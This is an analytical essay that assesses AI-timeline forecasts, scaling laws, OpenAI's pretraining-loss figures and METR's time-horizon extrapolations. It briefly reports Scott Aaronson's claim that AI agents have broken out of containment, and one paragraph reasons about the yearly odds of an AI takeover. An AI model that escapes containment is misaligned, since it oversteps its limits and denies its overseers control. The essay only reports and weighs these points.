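Christiano's one-third is for superintelligence, which would normally come after a SAR, so his probability of a SAR within a year should be higher than that and may be close to Mowshowitz's. By contrast, Clark and Greenblatt forecast almost the same event by the same date, but Clark's probability is twice as high.

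Prominent sceptics are harder to fit into such a table because they seldom attach dates and probabilities to their views. Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, has argued for years that large language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread through the economy. Both views could be correct even if a company automates most of its own research in 2027.

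### Eighteen months of forecasts

The broadest recent comparison of forecasts with results is by the writer Benjamin Todd. In October 2026 he reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it, and anyone who read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have forecast well.

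| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
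| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts on both tests were higher than most other forecasters' but still far too low. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. AI solved one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of current AI,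 called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. If a score doubles every few months, it might go from 2% to 4%, then to 8%, 16% and 32%. Someone who sees only the first step may expect another two-point gain, to 6%, because they don't recognize that the first step is a doubling, just like the later one from 16% to 32%.

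The cautious forecasters did better on the economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd also thinks his median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high. So the forecasters mostly underestimated AI's capabilities but were about right on how little the rest of the world would change.

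This scorecard is limited evidence, because Todd chose the questions after seeing the results and was one of the people he scored. The misses are also related. If AI in general improves faster than people expect, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low, so the five misses may amount to only one or two independent mistakes. And anyone who always predicts rapid progress will score well in a period of rapid progress, regardless of skill.

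### Two forecasters who kept revising

Ajeya Cotra's forecast went out of date much faster. On 14 January 2026 she predicted what AI's time horizon on software tasks, at a 50% success rate, would be by the end of the year. The record then was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Her median was 24 hours, with a middle range of 15 to 40. In February METR estimated that Anthropic's newest model had a time horizon of 12 hours.

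The estimate of 12 hours was still below Cotra's median of 24, so it did not by itself prove her forecast wrong. But as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), one more doubling would reach her median, and ten months remained. She no longer found it very plausible that AI would still fail at half of 24-hour tasks by December, and her new guess was more than 100 hours. The 12-hour estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. Cotra, who now works at METR, relied partly on other evidence, such as AI agents writing a browser and a compiler that would take a person weeks or months.

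Greenblatt's probabilities have gone down as well as up. At the beginning of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. In August he lowered it to 15% in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Progress that year had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but he had thought a much bigger jump was possible, and he saw no particular reason to expect one in the next two years. Eight months later he gave almost 30% for nearly the same date.

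Greenblatt explained each change and published it promptly, as a careful forecaster should. But he lowered his probability from 25% to 15% after a few months of news, then nearly doubled it after another few months. The people who moved their dates closer in November 2026 were also reacting to recent news, and they could move them back if progress is slow in the spring. Mowshowitz makes a different complaint. He says many of the people who revised their forecasts in November had ignored what the companies had been reporting for months. If he is right, those forecasters were catching up on old evidence, and their sudden revisions make the METR report seem more significant than it was.

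### AI 2027 so far

*AI 2027* includes many numbers, partly so that people could check them later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, they estimated the actual pace of change relative to the scenario, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI's valuation took six months to reach that figure, in October, so it moved at about a third of the predicted pace.

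Combining all the quantities gave a pace of roughly 65% for 2025, though the result depends on the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped related predictions into categories, and different averages of those categories gave between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse measure and used the grouped result, which was less favorable to them, as their headline figure.

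OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The clearest miss was SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. The length of programming tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph they originally published, which contained an error. The speed-up of AI research was also behind, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of how useful AI was in early 2025.

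*AI 2027* described 2025 more accurately in words than in numbers. AI agents for everyday errands appeared but did not attract many users, while agents for programmers spread quickly. Its predictions about politics in 2026 have been less accurate. It describes China merging its AI research into a single national effort that year, but Chinese companies are still building rival models.

More recent data have improved the grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo later added a preliminary figure of 75% as of July 2026, and Todd cites the group's August estimate of 70–90%. The scenario's decisive year, 2027, begins about 21 months after its publication and ends 33 months after it, when superintelligence arrives. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, these intervals would become 32 and 51 months, so the events of that year would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, superintelligence would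 arrive around the end of 2028, and at 90% in the spring of 2028, still somewhat later than in the scenario.

This projection assumes that reality will stay behind the story by the same proportion, which is doubtful because the lag could grow or shrink. Growth in computing power and in the number of researchers may slow, and when Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for this in February, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030. But Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that the story reaches only five months later. Overall progress can be behind the story even while AI speeds up research more than it does at that point in the story.

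More importantly, 2025 was easier to predict. *AI 2027* describes fairly ordinary progress that year, followed by an unprecedented feedback loop in 2027. The grades are good evidence that its authors understood the industry they were describing, but weaker evidence about the loop, because none of the graded predictions depended on it.

### Bold predictions that failed

Several famous people have made worse predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent public claims about AI and had graded five by August. The prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was correct, and the other four were wrong. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025, and Altman had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Elon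 Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had suggested years earlier that hospitals would soon stop needing radiologists.

The ledger's success rate of one in five seems inconsistent with Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The results differ partly because the ledger covers the most prominent claims, which tend to be the boldest. It also grades each claim as a hit or a miss at the deadline, so a prediction that comes true eight months late counts the same as one that never comes true. Todd focused more on how late the predictions were. Both approaches matter for a claim about 2027, because a leader who correctly predicts what will happen but expects it a year too early would still be wrong about 2027.

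Sceptics have also made confident mistakes. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, danluu checked the record of Zitron, a widely cited critic of the industry. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said the big technology firms were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it was 30% higher than a year earlier.

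Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, makes a broader criticism of sceptics. He says that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed to be alarmed if AI agents broke out of containment or AI solved Millennium Prize problems. He argues in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that both have now happened, and that many sceptics have simply picked a new sign to wait for. This is a fair criticism of people who changed their test after AI passed it, but it does not apply to Erdil, who accepts that AI has improved dramatically and doubts only that it can keep improving itself very quickly without much more computing power.

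### What a good record is worth

A forecaster's record is most useful when the next question resembles the earlier ones. Someone who forecast FrontierMath scores well will probably forecast the next mathematics test well too. Whether superintelligence will arrive in 2027 is a different kind of question. FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a computer can check, and Todd had expected a larger gap between solving such problems and having new ideas. He was wrong about that in mathematics, which should make people more open to the view that AI will soon have good ideas about AI research too. But a forecaster could have predicted every test score and revenue figure correctly by extending existing trends, while superintelligence in 2027 requires those trends to steepen sharply.

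Patel is a useful example because he used to argue the other side. He writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that for a year and a half he was one of the main people arguing that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He still thinks it naive to conclude that a system like GPT-6 could do all office work. His new forecast therefore cannot be explained by lifelong enthusiasm, but by his own account, his view at the beginning of the year was far off.

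Reaching the end of 2027 without superintelligence would be only mild evidence against a forecaster like Christiano. Suppose a reader trusts him and an imaginary sceptic equally. Christiano gives a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year, and the sceptic gives 5%. If a year passes with neither a slowdown nor superintelligence, Christiano will have given that result a 67% chance and the sceptic 95%. The reader's trust in Christiano should then fall from 50% to 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.95), or about 41%. If superintelligence does arrive, it should rise to 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.05), or about 87%.

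Nobody can build a record of forecasting AI catastrophe, because it would happen only once. If the true risk of an AI takeover were 10% every year, the chance of getting through five years without one would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. Five years without a takeover would be likely whether the annual risk was 10% or 0.1%, so people who hold those two estimates have to settle their disagreement by argument.

### Who becomes a forecaster, and who employs them

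Most people who spend their careers estimating when AI will become superhuman chose the work because they thought it might happen soon. People who think it is far off are more likely to do something else. The result was visible at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley where Kokotajlo ran a role-playing exercise. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, many attendees were "AGI-pilled", or convinced that human-level AI is near, and people who think AI is practically useless were less well represented.

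The forecasters also help one another. Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments on her November post about the METR report, in which a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Patel's essay credits Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with working on significant parts of it. This is not improper, and it probably improves the essays. But Cotra, Patel and the AI Futures Project all became more worried in the same two weeks, after reading the same report and talking to some of the same people, so their views should not count as three independent pieces of evidence.

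In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, posted in June 2025, Valentine (2025) suggested a test for the whole community on LessWrong, a forum where many of these forecasters write. The post compared the community's talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually repeats itself. Valentine predicted that in 2028 people would admit that their dates had slipped a little and still insist that AGI was just around the corner. If the world then feels much as it did in 2025, Valentine proposed, they should seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Setting such a test in advance is a good idea, though Valentine admitted to not knowing how to define "basically like it does today". AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, so the condition looks unlikely to be met, at least on capabilities.

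Money is the other common reason for distrust. AI companies raise large sums on the promise of rapid progress, so their leaders gain from short timelines. That is a good reason to check their claims, but a poor way to tell which forecasts are wrong. danluu mentions sceptics who call everyone on the other side a self-interested liar, and responds by listing investments that amount to little more than ordinary index funds. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now, which would hold OpenAI back. Erdil and Clark both work for companies that are racing to build the technology. Clark gives at least a 60% chance that AI can do AI research on its own by about the end of 2028, and Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of the explosion that might follow by then.

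## Check the growth of computing power and training efficiency

Erdil considers an intelligence explosion much less likely than Kokotajlo does, partly because he doubts that AI can keep improving itself quickly without far more computing power. Many sceptics of short timelines used to argue more simply that AI had improved because companies trained ever larger models, and that this method was reaching its limits. Both arguments depend on how fast computing power is growing and how much companies gain from it.

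### Scaling laws

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text and code. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training strengthens the behavior that led to good results. Loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, and several colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The podcast CoRecursive uses the plots from that paper to explain why adding more chips worked so well. Loss falls as a power law in compute, in the amount of data and in the size of the model. For compute, the law is:

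L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. The exponent α was about 0.05 in the 2020 paper. Multiplying compute by 10 therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. A loss of 1.00 would fall to 0.89 with ten times the compute and to 0.79 with a hundred times. The second improvement is slightly smaller than the first and takes ten times as much additional compute. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

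Companies must therefore keep multiplying their inputs to reduce loss by the same percentage each time. If compute grows by the same factor every year, loss should fall by the same percentage every year, so the absolute drop should get slightly smaller each time. Better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so C can also stand for effective compute.

### Chips, electricity and money

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You puts the growth at 2.5 times a year, well below the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. There are signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that these signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

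Epoch AI, which produced these estimates, has also published a doubling time of seven months, in Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That figure is for the total capacity of AI chips rather than each quarter's sales, and it covers the period since 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge.

A company that wants to run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, needs capacity for inference (running a trained model) as much as capacity for training. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while its raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. Inference capacity can grow faster because running a model depends heavily on memory. The chips have to hold the model's weights in fast memory and read them repeatedly, and newer chips have improved at this more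 than their arithmetic speed suggests. Memory also limits the size of models, since a company may be able to train a model that is too large to run cheaply.

Even so, there may not be enough computing capacity. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. In a shortage, the company can't use the chips that run its AI researchers to serve paying customers.

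Electricity and money set looser limits, at least for now. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the AI chips it had counted would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors, not including servers and buildings. Buying the chips already cost tens of billions of dollars a quarter. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

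Spending cannot keep quadrupling every year for long. If Anthropic's did, it would rise from an annual rate of about $40 billion in late 2026 to $160 billion in late 2027, $640 billion in late 2028 and $2.6 trillion in late 2029, which is roughly Italy's yearly output. A company whose spending grows faster than the world's supply of chips must also buy a larger share of them each year or pay more for each one. Spending $160 billion a year looks possible and spending $2.6 trillion doesn't, so a lack of money is much more likely to cause a slowdown around the end of the decade than in 2027.

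### Getting more from the same compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a company could reach the same ability a year later with a sixth of the training compute. If its compute also grew 2.5-fold, as fast as sales of new chips, its effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) would grow 15-fold. With no growth in compute, effective compute would still grow sixfold, about two-thirds as fast on the logarithmic scale that scaling laws use.

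Anthropic has since given some support to a high estimate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders have typically overestimated the compute behind its models. Researchers calculate efficiency by comparing a model's ability with the compute they think it took, so if they overestimate the compute for recent models, they will underestimate how much algorithms have improved.

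*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports a much lower figure from a small experiment. Patel and Han took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations of the two. With 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

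The experiment covered only public pretraining methods. Its models also used one ten-millionth of the compute of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, and some algorithms may help only at large scale. So 1.9-fold is probably too low for the leading companies, but the wide gap between 1.9 and 6 shows that outsiders know little about how fast training efficiency is improving.

The split between compute and algorithms affects the 2027 forecasts. *AI 2027* assumed that algorithms contribute half of progress, so making algorithmic progress four times as fast would make overall progress 2.5 times as fast. If algorithms contribute two-thirds, the same speedup would make overall progress 3 times as fast. But researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so efficiency would probably not keep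 growing sixfold if the supply of chips stopped growing.

### OpenAI's loss record

AI companies rarely publish the loss of their best models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did so on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that companies use loss to set shared safety standards. He describes pretraining as building a compressor, because a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space, and argues that most of what AI can do comes from pretraining.

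The post reports log-perplexity, which is another name for loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute it. At each point in the text, we take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average of these numbers. If a model gave the right token a probability of 80% in one place and 20% in another, the numbers would be 0.22 and 1.61, and the loss would be 0.92.

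OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of code from its codebase, which it had kept out of their training. The losses below come from the announcement, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
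|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Two days later METR published its analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's results, excluding an unreleased internal model. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Under a standard scaling law with steady growth in inputs, the decline should have slowed slightly.

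The evidence that loss fell faster is stronger than the evidence for a factor of seven. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR's estimates range from four to ten depending on how it fits the trend. The factor also depends on the baseline. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or nearly 0.06 a year. The 2026 rate is less than three times that average.

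The comparison looks so dramatic because OpenAI's earlier trend was almost flat. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 and has been large since.

### Why loss fell faster

One possible explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, the code name for a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI then applied these improvements in larger training runs with newly available computing power. Outsiders usually estimate that the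 largest runs take three or four months. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, so there was time for at least one such run.

gw did not claim to be sure of this but thought METR should have included it as the explanation to beat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement fits the idea, since it describes the model as the product of "years of research and big bets" in pretraining and other areas, though companies tend to write that way about every new product.

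Part of the pattern could also come from the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the new tokenizer produces longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. Without a correction, the models after GPT-4 would look worse than they were, which would account for some of the flat stretch. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so it could not explain the drop in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole graph might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-out text.

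That text is also all code. A company could lower its loss on code by adding more code to the training mix, and its models might improve much less at predicting other text. OpenAI also plotted loss against the date instead of training compute, which Raschka would have preferred, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the drop came from larger training runs and how much from better algorithms, let alone how much AI itself caused.

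Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, and METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat. The two companies used different texts, so their curves are not directly comparable, but this pattern fits the idea that much of OpenAI's sudden drop was catching up. Catching up probably does not explain all of it, because Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster without a stall to recover from. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, its loss should soon return to a slower decline, so its next few models will be a good test.

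### Is scaling running out?

After staying flat for nearly three years, OpenAI's loss has fallen from about 0.91 to below 0.8, so the company's record no longer fits the argument that pretraining has stopped working. Forecasters who ruled out superhuman AI in the 2020s because larger training runs had stopped improving results should now drop that reason. The argument was already weaker than it looked, because OpenAI's models kept improving by other means during those years.

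The cost of progress is still a serious objection. Each improvement requires companies to multiply their effective compute again, the supply of new chips is growing less than half as fast as it did in 2023, and spending cannot quadruple for many more years. Unless algorithms improve fast enough to compensate, progress should slow around the end of the decade. This gives forecasters a reason to put a lot of probability on the next few years and spread the rest over a long time afterwards, as Lifland does. It gives them little reason to rule out 2027, because companies seem able to get the money and chips for another year of growth.

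### What loss leaves out

A falling loss means that pretrained models are getting better at prediction, but the models companies sell have also been through reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan also objects to using loss alone as a speed limit for AI, because large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved models but hardly changed their loss.

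In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models*, Ivanov tried to measure this effect in models whose weights anyone can download. Some of these are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Among reasoning models with the same loss, the ECI score still rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). So around half of the progress came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov was unsure whether this also holds for the leading companies' closed models.

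Loss can also fall much faster without a matching jump in test scores. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen linearly by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. METR found no break in the trend of either this index or its own in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, above the trend, but Bogaart and colleagues point out that this is a single data point.

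On 5 December three METR researchers proposed an explanation for the mismatch, according to a summary by Techkoll. Models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning, and both indices let them produce plenty. Improvements in this skill could have raised scores while OpenAI's loss was flat, and better pretraining could have contributed more of the gains in 2026. Total progress would then look steady although its source had changed. METR presents this only as a possibility, but if it is right, a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls does not imply anything close to a sevenfold change in the pace of progress.

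OpenAI expects a great deal from lower losses. Pachocki wrote that AI could conceivably bring an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 would take about five or six months at the 2026 rate, or roughly three years at the earlier rate. OpenAI would therefore reach its next milestone in 2027 if the new trend continues, or near the end of the decade if the old trend returns.

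Nobody knows whether a model in that range could do AI research on its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI did not learn that a loss of 0.76 was enough for groundbreaking mathematics until it had such a model.

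## Extrapolate the length of tasks AI can complete

Many forecasters extrapolate abilities directly, rather than loss. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of the tasks AI can complete. Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Part of its appeal is that a week of an engineer's work is easier to picture than 161 points on a capability index.

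### How METR measures a time horizon

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian describe the procedure in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR's suite has 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, each with instructions and a program that scores the result. Usually about four software engineers make a timed attempt at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's human time. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable timing, often because too few people succeeded, so an expert estimates the time instead.

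Each AI model then attempts the same tasks without help, several times each. The scoring program records every run as a success or a failure, and the time the model takes doesn't count. In its standard method METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time and p is the probability that the model succeeds. The constant β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and α moves the whole curve towards longer or shorter tasks. The horizon at success rate q is the human time at which p equals q:

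t = 2^([α − log(q / (1 − q))] / β)

Suppose a hypothetical model has α = 4 and β = 0.4, with t measured in minutes. At a 50% success rate, the logarithm inside the brackets is zero, so the horizon is 2¹⁰ minutes, or about 17 hours. At 80%, the logarithm is 1.39, so the horizon for the same model and the same runs is only about 93 minutes.

A model with a 50% time horizon of 17 hours tends to solve some 17-hour tasks nearly every time and fail at others nearly every time, rather than having an even chance at each. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Running a model again and keeping the best attempt therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

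### The trend since 2019

METR published its first estimates in March 2025, when the best model could complete tasks of just under an hour and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The first four rows below come from that release, and the last comes from Cotra.

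| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes–12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The new suite also changed figures that people were already citing. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher released on 3 January, gives Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes. By the end of the month, METR had raised its estimate for the model by half an hour, mainly because it had changed the tasks.

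The doubling time depends even more on the choice of tasks and starting year:

| Suite | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Version 1.0 | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Version 1.0 | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

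METR rounds its estimated doubling time of 196 days up to seven months. With the new tasks, the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in their range of difficulty, and admits that it had no rigid rule for choosing them. So someone could honestly report that time horizons grow either fourfold or seventeenfold a year.

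METR kept adding models to the plot until Claude Mythos in May 2026. By then the best models were succeeding at most tasks in the suite, so METR needed harder ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's update of 20 November, includes tasks that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

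A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. That is much faster than the original seven months, but the acceleration isn't new, since both versions of the old suite gave a doubling time at least as short for the period since 2024. The update is good evidence that the faster trend, which many people doubted when it depended on a handful of models, has lasted another year.

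### From a work week to a work year

Forecasters often extend the trend to a work year, about 2,000 hours. If the current horizon is H hours and it doubles every D months, the wait is:

months = D × log₂(2,000 / H)

The horizon has to grow 50-fold, or 5.6 doublings, to reach a 40-hour work week. That would take about 20 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and more than 39 months if each takes seven.

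The calculation can also start from the 80% horizon. METR's May estimate of 3.1 hours for the Mythos preview is 9.3 doublings short of a work year. The dates below count from 20 November for the 50% horizon and from 8 May for the 80% horizon.

| Success rate | Current horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | February 2029 | October 2031 |

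Reasonable choices about reliability and which trend to use change the date by more than three years, but none of the four dates is in 2027. By the end of 2027, the 50% horizon would reach roughly 530 hours (about three months of work) at the faster pace and 150 hours (a little less than a month) at the slower pace. Even a doubling time of 89 days, the fastest in METR's January release, gives April 2028. To reach a work year by the end of 2027, the horizon would have to double every 2.4 months, starting now.

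A steady exponential trend in the length of tasks AI can complete does not by itself support the 2027 forecasts. They require either that this length grow faster than exponentially or that AI research become automatable before AI can complete tasks that take a person a year of work, and both assumptions are disputed.

### How far to trust the numbers

The estimates are weakest for long tasks, which matter most to the extrapolation. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks above eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. When a model fails at so few tasks, those failures determine where the curve crosses 50%, and the confidence interval becomes very wide. The two ends of Opus 4.6's interval are 3.6 doublings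 apart, which alone moves the projected date by 13 months on the fast trend and by 25 months on the slow one. There is little reason to think that the estimate of "about a work week" for GPT-6 Astra is much more exact.

Errors in the human times affect the estimated horizons more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, posted on LessWrong on 29 November, reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. METR counts only successful human attempts, and including the failed ones raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two engineers would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

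If the human completion times are all too short by the same factor, every model's time horizon is too short by that factor too, and the slope on a logarithmic scale stays the same. A 2.3-fold error equals about 1.2 doublings, or four months on the fast trend.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had assigned stronger engineers to the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data to check. If METR did assign them this way, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than the plot shows.

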